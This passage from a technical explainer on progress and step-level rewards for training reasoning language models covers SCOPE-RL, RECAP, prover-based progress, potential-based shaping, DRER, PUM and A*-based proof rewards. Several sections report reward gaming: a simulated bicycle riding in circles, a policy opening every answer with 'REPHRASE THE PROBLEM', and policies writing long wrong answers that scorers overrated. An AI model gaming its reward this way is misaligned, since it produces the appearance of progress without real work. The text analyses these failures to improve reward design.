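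Similarity is also an imperfect guide to new information. "E is taller than G" and "E is taller than H" differ by one letter, so an embedding model may well count the second as a repeat, although it is a separate fact. In the height example, penalizing similar sentences would catch some detours by chance, but it could also penalize a necessary step such as "A is taller than D" after "A is taller than C". A restatement in very different words could go unpenalized. A true, new statement can also be irrelevant, as when the film policy first mentioned that Jean-Claude Van Damme starred in one of Lam's American films.

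### Asking a model what each step contributes

Classifying steps by their role with a language model can be more flexible than using a similarity score. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to split each correct solution into steps and give each step one of five labels. A useful step makes real progress, a mechanical one carries out routine work such as expanding an expression, and a redundant one repeats something already established. A reversion abandons or casts doubt on correct earlier reasoning. The fifth label is for errors, which can occur even when the final answer is correct.

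A wrong answer earns 0. For a right answer with $N$ steps, the reward is

$$Q = S_u \times \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\ln(N+1)}$$

where $S_u$ is the share of useful steps and $r_k$ is the share of steps with each of the other labels. The weights $\lambda_k$ are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors. The last factor favours shorter solutions.

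Consider a solution with six useful steps, two mechanical and two redundant.

| Solution | Useful share | Penalty factor | Length factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps | 0.60 | 0.950 | 0.455 | 0.259 |
| Without the redundant steps | 0.75 | 0.988 | 0.477 | 0.353 |
| Without the mechanical steps either | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.507 |

Removing the redundant steps raises the reward by 36%, mostly because the share of useful steps goes up. The explicit penalties have little effect. The small weight on mechanical steps therefore understates their effect on the reward, because they lower the useful share as much as redundant steps do. The policy can gain a lot by leaving out routine calculations, as long as it still gets the right answer.

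SCOPE-RL used this reward in the second of two training stages. The first stage broke hard problems into smaller questions with checkable answers. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over four mathematics and science benchmarks. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the useful steps for the evaluation.

| Training problems | Method | Accuracy (%) | Useful steps (%) | Tokens per solution |
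|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | Outcome reward only | 55.80 | 56.79 | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math | First stage | 65.86 | 60.73 | 6,948 |
| DAPO-Math | Both stages | 66.35 | 64.52 | 5,815 |
| Big-Math | Outcome reward only | 53.58 | 59.73 | 8,228 |
| Big-Math | First stage | 62.36 | 61.92 | 6,245 |
| Big-Math | Both stages | 64.79 | 66.47 | 5,994 |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the first stage. The step labels mainly made solutions shorter and raised the share of useful steps. Three mathematicians compared 200 pairs of correct solutions, and in 138 pairs at least two of them judged SCOPE-RL's solution less redundant than the outcome-trained model's.

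The second stage began with a model that scored 65.86%, and it lowered accuracy when the reward was missing any one of three parts. Accuracy fell to 58.81% without the useful share, 60.86% without the penalties, and 63.33% without the length factor. The penalties' large effect is odd, since they usually change the reward by only a few percent. Liu and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between runs.

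To check Gemini's evaluation labels, two experts labelled about 1,250 steps as useful or not. They agreed with each other on 90% of the steps, and Gemini agreed with their shared labels on 88%. This agreement is far better than the near-chance agreement that *PRO-Step* found on whether a passage gave useful new information. But the check did not cover GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the training labels, or the distinctions between mechanical, redundant and reverting steps.

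None of the five labels clearly fits an off-target conclusion, either. "E is taller than G" is correct and doesn't repeat or reverse anything. The judge could label it mechanical. But the evaluation instructions reserve "useful" for steps that advance the solution and also assign it to any step that fits no other label. These two rules conflict when a step is new and non-routine but doesn't advance the solution.

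### Credit for steps that later steps use

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, address this gap by looking at how later steps use each step. A correct, new step can still be redundant if no later step depends on it. In their method, RECAP, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a finished solution and links one step to another if the second uses the first. A link can mean that the earlier step is necessary, that it gives helpful context, or that the later step merely restates it.

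Credit then flows backwards. The final answer starts with a credit of 1, and each step passes its credit to the steps it used:

$$\text{credit}(i) = \sum_{j} \frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_{p}\gamma_{pj}}\,\text{credit}(j)$$

The first sum covers every later step $j$ that uses step $i$, and the sum in the denominator covers every step $p$ that $j$ uses. The weight $\gamma$ is highest for necessary steps, lower for context and zero for restatements. In the padded height proof, "A is taller than D" leads to the answer and "A is taller than C" leads to "A is taller than D", so both get a credit of 1. The 21 detours don't lead to the answer, so they get 0 even if they are new.

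RECAP uses this credit to adjust each step's share of the solution's advantage. It also multiplies the credit by a factor based on whether the step made the known answer more probable, because a lot of later reasoning can depend on a wrong step. If we ignore that factor and treat all 23 steps of the padded proof as equally long, each detour gets 0.7 times the solution's advantage and each of the two proof steps gets about 4.2 times. These figures use the setting from the researchers' tests of each component. Training still encourages each detour in a successful solution, but only about a sixth as strongly as each proof step.

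Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 2,000 mathematics problems. Three language models then labeled the steps with no path to the answer. These made up 20% to 25% of the steps after ordinary GRPO, 10% to 14% after GRPO with a simple length penalty, and under 6% after RECAP. RECAP's accuracy was 2.0 to 3.7 points higher than GRPO's on each of four benchmarks, and its solutions were 8% to 31% shorter. On a second 7-billion-parameter model, which already wrote long reasoning, RECAP was again more accurate than GRPO, but its solutions were slightly longer.

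To separate the effect of the links from that of uneven credit, the researchers ran a control that kept each solution's credit values but randomly assigned them to the wrong steps. Solutions averaged 340 tokens, close to RECAP's 352, but accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.1%. Uneven credit alone shortened the solutions, but the accuracy gain depended on giving the credit to the right steps.

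## Measuring progress by the change in the chance of success

RECAP works backwards from a finished solution to find the steps that the answer used. A progress reward looks forward instead, and pays for a step if it makes a right answer more likely. Let $V(s)$ be the chance that a model reaches the right answer when it continues from the text $s$. If a step turns the text $s_{t-1}$ into $s_t$, its progress is

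$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage of the step. GRPO's advantage has the same purpose but compares whole solutions.

In the earlier height problem, a policy must decide whether A is taller than D, and it might get this right 40% of the time.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| E is taller than G | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
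| A is taller than C | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| F is taller than H | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A is taller than D | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

The two detours are true and new, and they earn nothing. The total is 0.6, which is the final chance minus the starting chance. This always holds, because each chance in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign (the sum "telescopes"):

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\right] = V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

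With 5 points for the right answer, the clean proof therefore scores 5.6, and so does the proof with all 21 detours. The detours alone end without an answer, so the chance of success falls to zero and they score −0.4. With 1 point per true step, the same three traces scored 7, 28 and 21. Padding no longer raises the score, and detours are penalized only if they distract the policy or use up its length limit, because the chance of success then falls and their progress is negative.

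Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so researchers estimate it from sampled continuations, as Shao and colleagues did for their soft labels. If three of eight continuations sampled before the step succeed, and six of eight sampled after it succeed, the estimated progress is 0.375.

Estimates of the chance of success from a few sampled continuations are noisy. At a true chance of 0.4, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.24. A detour that doesn't change the chance of success will therefore often seem to raise or lower it by about 0.25. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 takes about 190 continuations at each point. If the estimate after one step is also used as the estimate before the next, the errors at intermediate steps cancel when the rewards are summed, so they don't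 accumulate over a long solution, though the credit for each step is still noisy.

### The bicycle and the shaping theorem

Penalizing lost progress matters as much as rewarding gains. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on the part of each loop that led towards the goal. If moving ten metres forward earns 10 points and moving ten metres back loses none, every loop earns 10 points. Subtracting 10 points for the way back brings the total for each loop to zero.

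A reasoning policy could also earn reward without making net progress. Suppose it makes a mistake that lowers its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3, then notices and corrects it. Its progress is −0.5 and then +0.5. If a developer rounded negative progress up to zero, perhaps to avoid discouraging exploration, the training setup would give the policy a reward of 0.5 each time it made and fixed such a mistake.

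Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this. Their answer is potential-based shaping. Choose a function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives every state a number, and pay for each move from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the original task. Adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The reason is the telescoping sum again. Over a whole attempt, the discounted extra rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no policy can affect the state it starts from. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

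The potential can be anything, even a bad guess about which states are promising. Any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy earn the most reward in some task, unless the developer knows more about how the task works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the developer has certain kinds of knowledge about how actions change the state.

For written reasoning, the important condition is the one about the end. Text only grows, so a policy never returns to an earlier state, and any step reward can be written as a difference in potential. For example, one point per true step is the change in the number of true steps so far. The theorem doesn't apply to this reward because the potential is 2 at the end of the clean height proof and 23 at the end of the padded one. To satisfy the condition, the developer would have to subtract all the points at the end.

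The chance of success is 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, so it isn't zero at every ending either. But the total progress then equals the outcome reward minus a constant, so adding it counts the outcome reward twice, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Gao and colleagues' Delta also telescopes, although it doesn't measure progress.

If shaping doesn't change the best policy, its benefit must come from faster learning. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several standard algorithms that keep a table of estimated values, a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potential as its initial estimates. How much shaping helps therefore depends on how good the potential is.

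### Progress for a different model

The chance of success depends on who continues the solution. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that it should not be the policy itself. They use a second model, the prover policy, and give each step the credit

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the chance that the policy $\pi$ succeeds after taking step $a$, $A^{\mu}$ is the progress the step makes for the prover $\mu$, and $\alpha$ is a weight. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict that progress.

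The policy's own progress adds nothing that the outcome reward doesn't already provide. For example, a policy might be equally likely to write either of two next steps, with a 0.1 chance of success after the first and 0.3 after the second. Training compares each step with the average of 0.2, so the outcome reward already gives them credits of −0.1 and +0.1. The policy's own progress has the same values, so adding it with $\alpha = 1$ doubles the credits to −0.2 and +0.2. This makes the update larger without changing its direction, as a higher learning rate would.

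This argument applies to exact values. With the few samples available in a real training run, the policy's own progress may still give less noisy credit than one reward spread over the whole solution. Setlur and colleagues discuss a method from the same period that estimates this progress with fresh continuations, but they expect smaller gains from it than from a separate prover.

A separate prover wouldn't help either if the credit for a step included the progress of all later steps, because the sum would telescope and the total would again be the outcome minus a constant. In the formula above, each step gets credit only for its own progress. This gives up the shaping theorem's guarantee but lets the prover influence what the policy learns.

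### Provers that are too strong or too weak

A prover that can solve the problem from anywhere succeeds equally often before and after every step, so it measures no progress. The same is true of a prover that never succeeds. A convenient way to make provers of intermediate strength is to let the policy try $K$ times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the policy's own chance after a step is $q$, this "best-of-$K$" prover succeeds with probability

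$$1 - (1-q)^K$$

For the two steps above, the formula gives these chances.

| Attempts $K$ | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts double the difference in the chance of success between the steps, and 32 nearly erase it. The right number of attempts depends on the policy. If the policy's chances of success in a single attempt were 0.7 and 0.9 after the two steps, even four attempts would shrink the difference from 0.20 to 0.01, so a strong policy may need a weaker prover.

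Setlur and colleagues found this pattern in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For the smallest model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the largest, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

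They also built a toy task in which the policy had to write a sequence of ten tokens containing a hidden run of five. With a prover of medium strength, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates. The outcome reward alone was ineffective. Weaker and stronger provers didn't improve on it, because the progress measured with them was close to zero almost everywhere.

Setlur and colleagues call a good prover "complementary" to the policy. Their theorem concerns one small update with learning rate $\eta$ and $\alpha = 1$. Up to constant factors, its proof puts the improvement in the policy's success rate at no less than

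$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[\text{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\,A^{\mu}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\right]$$

The first term measures how sharply the prover distinguishes between the steps that the policy might write. The second measures alignment, or whether the same steps raise both the prover's and the policy's chance of success. On this account, a complementary prover distinguishes sharply between steps but doesn't rank them too differently from the policy.

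The proof has a sign error, though, which makes the first term look more useful than it is. Consider a prover with the opposite ranking, which succeeds 76% of the time after the policy's worse step and 34% after its better one. For this choice the variance is 0.043 and the alignment −0.021, so the formula promises an improvement. But this prover's average chance is 0.55, so its progress is +0.21 for the worse step and −0.21 for the better one. The credits are then 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.31 for the worse step and 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 for the better one, and training would favour the worse step. Calculating the effect of a small update directly gives

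$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[\text{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\,A^{\pi}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\right]$$

The first term is now the policy's gain from the outcome reward alone, and the prover contributes only through the alignment term. The practical advice still holds, but it is stricter. A good prover ranks the steps in the same order as the policy and separates them more widely than the policy does. The best-of-4 prover does both, and its alignment term is about 0.021, compared with 0.010 for the policy's own progress.

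### What the Gemma experiments found

To train a PAV, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 partial solutions for each policy and sampled 20 continuations from each, about 6 million in all. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict the success rates. The best-of-$K$ provers needed no further sampling, because the formula converts the policy's success rate into the prover's.

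For reinforcement learning, they trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models on MATH problems. Adding the PAV's progress scores to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7 points over the outcome reward alone, and training needed only about a sixth of the samples to reach the same accuracy. The best prover for both policies was the original 2-billion-parameter model. Both policies overtook it within a few updates, but its progress scores still helped. The trained 2-billion-parameter policy also solved more problems given up to 128 attempts at each, so it hadn't just become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

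This result was striking in October 2024 because earlier process rewards trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome training by only 1 or 2 points. The setup is now dated, however, because solutions were limited to 512 tokens, a small fraction of what reasoning models have written since. The 2-billion-parameter policy also learned from the scores of a model more than four times its size, which may account for part of its gain.

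A failure in the same project shows why the subtraction is necessary. When the reward used the prover's chance of success after each step instead of its progress, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover still succeeds after such a step. If its chance of success is 0.9 before and after, rephrasing earns 0.9 when the reward is the chance itself and 0 when the reward is progress. A correct answer would have earned more, but the policy settled on rephrasing and never found the better solution. Several training runs ended similarly.

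In theory, rewarding a step by the prover's chance of success after it is equivalent to rewarding the change in that chance. If training could compare all possible next steps, the chance before the step would be the same for each, so subtracting it would not affect the comparison. In practice, training uses only the steps that the policy happens to sample. If the reward is the chance after the step, a trivial step can earn a large positive reward and come to dominate the policy before the alternatives are sampled.

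### Stopping early to measure accuracy

The later versions have other aims as well as accuracy. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, from August 2025, uses progress to shorten the reasoning of models that think at length before they answer. It measures progress without training a scorer. A program cuts the reasoning at words such as "however", "so" and "wait", leaving at least 100 tokens between cuts. At each cut, it inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer immediately. The model answers five times at each cut, and the share of right answers is the accuracy at that point. The reward for a segment is the change in accuracy from one cut to the next.

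The policy gives the forced answer itself, but it can't go on thinking after the cut as it normally would. The forced answer therefore works like a weaker prover, and it measures something other than the policy's own progress, which should add nothing. A model that will eventually solve the problem may have a chance of success near 1 all along, while its accuracy when it has to stop rises only as it works out the solution.

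Most segments leave the accuracy unchanged, which makes the rewards sparse. The researchers therefore gave such a segment a share of the next change if one followed within four segments. The share is 0.7 for the segment just before the change, then 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24 for the earlier ones. With this bonus, the sum of the rewards no longer telescopes. Four unchanged segments before a gain of 0.4 add about 0.71, which raises the total from 0.4 to 1.11. A policy that could predict a gain would get more reward by delaying it.

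Nothing like that happened in the experiments. The table gives results for the version trained with PPO on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and on DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 12,605 | 7,065 |
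| Distilled, 1.5B | MATH-500 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 4,960 | 2,400 |
| Distilled, 7B | AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 10,529 | 6,675 |
| Distilled, 7B | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 3,796 | 2,024 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 8,515 | 6,744 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | MATH-500 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 3,105 | 2,391 |

Solutions became 21% to 52% shorter, and accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points, usually downwards. For the smaller distilled model, training on the outcome reward alone shortened the average AIME solution only to 11,111 tokens, while using plain differences without the bonus shortened it to 8,638. DeepSeek-R1 flagged overthinking in 312 of that model's 500 MATH solutions before training and 126 afterwards.

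It's unclear why the plain differences shorten solutions. A segment that doesn't change the chance of success gets zero reward, which is not a penalty. The paper treats zero reward as suppressing such segments but doesn't test how.

The measurements take a lot of compute. A solution usually has 10 to 20 segments, so measuring it requires 50 to 100 extra answers of up to 768 tokens each. One update took about 20 minutes on eight A100 processors.

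### Comparing an answer with and without its reasoning

A cheaper method avoids sampling continuations. He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, introduced Dynamic Reasoning Efficiency Reward (DRER) in September 2025. The policy writes its reasoning, and the program then reads off how probable the policy finds the known right answer, once with the reasoning in front of it and once without. Let $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ be the average log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in the two cases. The reward is

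$$R_q = \tanh(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}})$$

The tanh function keeps the progress reward between −1 and 1. If the answer is a single token and the reasoning raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the reward is 0.6. If the probability stays at 0.4, the reward is 0. A correct answer in the right format earns 3 points and a wrong answer loses 0.5, so the progress reward can never raise a wrong answer's total above that of a correct, properly formatted one.

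DRER gives one score to the whole chain of reasoning. Twenty-one detours that leave the final probability unchanged add nothing to the score, but they share the credit with the steps that raised the probability. DRER also shrinks the advantage of a response that is longer or shorter than nearly all the correct responses to validation problems of similar difficulty. At eight tokens outside that range, the advantage shrinks to about 37% of its original size. Negative advantages shrink too, so training discourages an overlong wrong answer less than it otherwise would.

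He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on LogicTree, their own set of deduction puzzles with one to eight levels of reasoning. After 400 updates, which took about 50 hours on four processors, accuracy rose from 13% to 60% on average and from 0% to 31% on the deepest puzzles. Some of this gain comes from ordinary training on the same puzzles. Compared with GRPO and its variant DAPO, the runs with DRER learned faster and reached similar or higher final accuracy.

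The researchers also checked that the measure tracks useful reasoning. They sampled 500 grade-school mathematics problems and looked at those that the untrained model got wrong without reasoning but right with it. On these problems, reasoning raised the log-probability of the right answer by 2.46 on average, about a twelvefold increase in probability per token. On LogicTree the average increase was 1.8, or about sixfold.

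A higher probability doesn't mean that the text contains the argument, though. In one sample response in the paper, the reasoning consists of six generic lines, such as "Identify the conditions and implications in each statement", and never mentions any statement from the puzzle. The lines resemble the empty headings that Gao and colleagues' policy wrote, except that both answers here are correct. The paper also reports that DRER used 75% fewer tokens than the baselines, and one way to use fewer tokens is to write down less of the argument.

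### The Prefix Utility Model

*From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, June 2026) returned to sampled continuations but used a group of small models as provers. A prefix is the first part of a solution. Its gain for a small model is the model's success rate when it continues from the prefix, minus its success rate when it starts from the problem alone. The difference between the gains of two neighbouring prefixes is progress, because the rate for the problem alone cancels and leaves the change in success rate between the prefixes.

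The researchers took about 20,000 solutions to MATH problems from seven different models and cut each at six points, from 10% to 90% of its length. Six small models, with 2 billion parameters on average, each wrote eight continuations of every partial solution, so each measurement uses 48 continuations. The whole dataset took 6.72 million continuations. The researchers estimate that labelling *Math-Shepherd*'s data took 18.5 times as much computation, mainly because it used more continuations from a larger model.

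They then rescaled the gains, averaged them over the six models and turned them into 280,000 comparisons between prefixes of the same problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the Prefix Utility Model (PUM), on these comparisons to give the more useful prefix a higher score $U$. In reinforcement learning, they divided each solution into at most eight segments and used the change in $U$ over each segment as its advantage.

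The paper contrasts gain with value, which is the success rate after a prefix. Gain subtracts the success rate on the bare problem from value. This can't change which of two prefixes for the same problem scores higher, and the paper only compares prefixes for the same problem. Any advantage over a value model must therefore come from something else, such as averaging over six provers or learning from comparisons.

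Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three scorers built on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The PRM learned from *Math-Shepherd*'s labels. The process Q-value model (PQM) learned success rates from the same prefixes as PUM. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of math problems, weighted by the number of problems in each set.

| Scorer | With outcome reward (%) | Without outcome reward (%) |
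|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | – |
| PRM | 53.6 | 47.9 |
| PQM | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| PUM | 58.1 | 57.2 |

PUM was the only scorer that did better than the outcome reward alone. Without an outcome reward, the runs with the PRM and PQM improved at first and then collapsed, as the policies wrote longer and longer responses that scored well but were wrong. PQM's rewards, like PUM's, were differences between the scores of neighbouring prefixes, so taking differences doesn't protect a policy from a flawed scorer. If a learned score drifts upwards as the text gets longer, every extra segment is rewarded as progress.

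PUM's scores helped most where right answers were rare. The researchers collected 5,700 problems that the policy had failed in all 16 attempts. GRPO learns almost nothing from such problems at first, because every attempt gets the same reward. After 20 updates, training on PUM alone was about 21 points ahead of GRPO, which needed roughly 5.4 times as many updates to catch up.

### Where correctness and utility disagree

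The scorers also differed in beam search on MATH-500, with Llama-3.1-8B writing the solutions. When the search grew from 4 candidates to 100, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 73.6% with PUM but fell from 43.2% to 23.0% with the PRM. A larger search is more likely to include text that the scorer overrates.

*Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels are themselves rough estimates of future success, so the comparison isn't quite the one between correctness and utility that the paper presents. A PRM trained on human labels might have done better or worse.

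The individual examples are clearer. In one problem, Margaret has 100 teacups and has used three at each of 24 tea parties. The task is to find how many four-cup parties will use up the rest. PUM picked a 195-token solution that finds the 28 remaining cups, divides by 4 and stops at 7. The PRM picked a 478-token solution that also reaches 7, but then restates the answer several times and starts to repeat the question. Nearly all of the additional text is true, but it doesn't help because the problem was already solved.

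PUM did less well in a second example, about the tangent to a curve. It chose a solution that finds the right slope and equation but makes an algebra slip in the last line and gives a wrong answer. The PRM chose a 1,122-token solution that contains the same correct equation but never states a final answer. By the definition of gain, the first solution has no value as it stands, while a model could still finish the second. PUM's preference was therefore an estimation error, which checking the last line would have caught.

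A prefix's utility also depends on the model that receives it. A prefix that skips routine steps can help a strong model but be too hard for a weak one to follow. A hint that lets a weak model succeed may also be redundant for a strong one. In the data for PUM, which prefixes were useful varied less between small models of similar ability than between models far apart in ability. The researchers trained one version of PUM that gave more weight to the weaker provers and another that gave more to the stronger. The first was better at choosing among solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, and the second at choosing among those by the more capable Qwen2.5-32B.

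The progress a step makes depends on which model's chance of success is being measured, while its correctness does not. An unjustified step, such as a lucky guess at the answer, may raise that chance, and a reward based only on progress would give the guess full credit.

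## Measuring distance to the goal in formal proofs and logic problems

In a logic problem with explicit facts and rules, a program can measure progress without a model by counting the deductions between a statement and the goal. In May 2026, Opedal and colleagues used this distance to train Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They changed only the reward and kept the problems and training algorithm the same, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of goal-based rewards.

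### Searching forwards from the facts

Forward deduction starts with the given facts, applies any rule whose premises it already has, adds the conclusion to the known facts, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Without guidance, it also derives conclusions that don't help reach the goal. In the height problem, it might compare everyone from E to L before it derives that A is taller than D.

A\* search, an algorithm from 1968, decides which statement to work from next. It gives each statement $c$ a priority

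$$f(c) = w(c) + h(c)$$

and takes the statement with the lowest value. The cost so far, $w(c)$, is 0 for a fact. For a conclusion, it is one more than the cost of its most expensive premise, so "A is taller than C" costs 1 and "A is taller than D" costs 2. The other term, $h(c)$, estimates the cost still to go. If $h$ never overestimates, A\* finds the shortest proof. If $h$ is 0 everywhere, A\* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which spreads outwards from the facts with no sense of direction.

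Opedal and colleagues estimated the remaining distance to the goal in two ways. One uses the true distance, which a program can compute because it has the whole problem. For example, "B is taller than C" is two steps from the goal, while "E is taller than F" is infinitely far away because no chain of deductions leads from it to A and D.

The other estimate, the dependency heuristic, treats a rule with two premises as if it needed only one. "E is taller than F" is then enough to derive "E is taller than D", which is enough to derive the goal, "A is taller than D". The heuristic therefore puts "E is taller than F", which is useless, two steps from the goal, the same distance as "B is taller than C".

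### Four rewards for a finished proof

The policy had to write each step as premises, a rule and a conclusion, so a program could check the whole proof. All four rewards were zero unless the attempt contained a complete, valid proof of the goal. The "correctness" reward was really an outcome reward that gave 1 to any such proof.

The other three rewards shrank as the proof became less direct. Let $x$ be the attempt's score and $x^*$ the score of a reference proof. For a valid proof,

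$$r = \exp\left(\beta\,(x^* - x)\right)$$

In the step-count reward, $x$ is the number of correct steps and $x^*$ is the number in the shortest proof. In the two A\*-based rewards, $x$ is the sum of the priorities of the distinct premises the attempt used, with either the true distance or the dependency heuristic as $h$. The reference is the trace that A\* produces.

The paper prints $\beta = \log(0.5)/x^*$, which is negative and would double the reward of a proof with twice the score. The text describes the opposite, that doubling the score halves the reward, and this requires $\beta = \log(2)/x^*$. With that correction, the formula simplifies to

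$$r = 2^{\,1 - x/x^*}$$

Under the step-count reward, the two-step height proof earns 1. Adding two detours makes the proof four steps long and lowers its reward to 0.5, and adding all 21 lowers it to about 0.0007. Without the proof, the 21 detours earn 0.

Step counts and A\* scores treat some detours differently. In an example from the paper's prompts, the task is to prove that Gary is quiet, given that Gary is nice. The proof derives that Gary is furry, then smart, then cold and finally quiet. The step "Gary is smart" is off-target and raises the step count from three to four, which lowers the step-count reward to about 0.79. But the A\*-based scores don't change, because they add up premises, and the proof already uses this detour's only premise, "Gary is nice".

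A detour from new premises is penalized far more heavily. Under the true distance, "E is taller than F" has an infinite priority, so the formula as written gives zero to a valid height proof whose only detour is through that statement. False detours may go unpenalized, because the step-count reward counts only correct steps, and an incorrect step invalidates an attempt only if the proof relies on it.

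### Accuracy against efficiency

Opedal and colleagues used two sets of problems. ProofWriter has short problems like the one about Gary, and the researchers kept those whose shortest proof is at least three levels deep. DeepRD has a much larger search space, with four to eight branches from a single starting fact and proofs five to ten levels deep. The untrained Llama models solved almost none of the problems in either set, so the researchers first trained them to imitate search traces, then applied GRPO with each of the four rewards.

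On ProofWriter, training with any of the four rewards improved on imitation alone. The plain correctness reward gave the highest accuracy, while the other three gave more efficient proofs. The step-count reward did best when efficiency was measured by the number of steps, and the A\*-based rewards did best when it was measured by the number of premises. At best, the 3-billion-parameter model proved 93.5% of the goals with an efficiency of 97.5%, compared with 79.6% and 94.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that was only given examples in its prompt.

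No reward gave the best results on both accuracy and efficiency. Efficiency is measured only on the proofs that a model gets right, so a model that solves only the easy problems can look very efficient.

The trade-off was sharper on DeepRD. The step-count reward led to efficient proofs but mostly lower accuracy than the A\*-based rewards, which led to lower accuracy than the correctness reward. For the 3-billion-parameter model, imitation without reinforcement learning led to higher accuracy than any of the four rewards.

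Imperfect distance estimates were more useful on these larger problems, mainly for generating traces to imitate. Models that imitated A\* with the true distance found efficient proofs but solved few problems. Those that imitated Dijkstra's algorithm, which uses no distance estimate, were the most accurate. With the true distance, A\* goes straight to the goal, so a model that imitates it has to choose the right branch without exploring any others, which is harder than reproducing a trace that includes some wrong branches.

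GRPO also failed to improve the 1-billion-parameter model on DeepRD with any of the rewards when training started from the weak policy learned by true-distance imitation. All of the rewards require a complete proof, so if every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A shortest-path reward of this kind therefore can't help a policy find its first proof, although it can rank the successful ones.

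### Counting open goals in Lean

In mathematics, the true distance to the goal is usually unknown, because measuring it would require knowing the shortest proof. In Lean, the goals still open in a proof offer a rough substitute. A proof starts with one goal, the theorem itself, and each tactic closes a goal, changes it or splits it into several. *LeanTree* (2025) describes open goals as holes in a proof, and the proof is finished when none remain.

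Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, turned the number of open goals into a reward. If a tactic changes the number from $g_{\text{before}}$ to $g_{\text{after}}$, it scores

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

They added this to the reward for successful proofs and did not change the reward for failed ones. They also tried a reward based on the number of tactics, and one for powerful tactics that automate many small steps. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter prover that could read Lean's error messages and revise its proof once. The table gives the share of MiniF2F problems that the prover solved within 32 attempts.

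| Reward | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.1 |
| Success or failure only | 68.4 |
| With tactic count | 69.2 |
| With automation | 68.0 |
| With fall in open goals | 67.2 |

On the 244-problem test, rewarding a fall in open goals led to three fewer solved problems, and counting tactics led to two more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Ji and colleagues kept the simple reward, which was evidently enough.

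It is also unclear what the tactic-count result supports. The paper describes fewer tactics as a sign of better reasoning, but its printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

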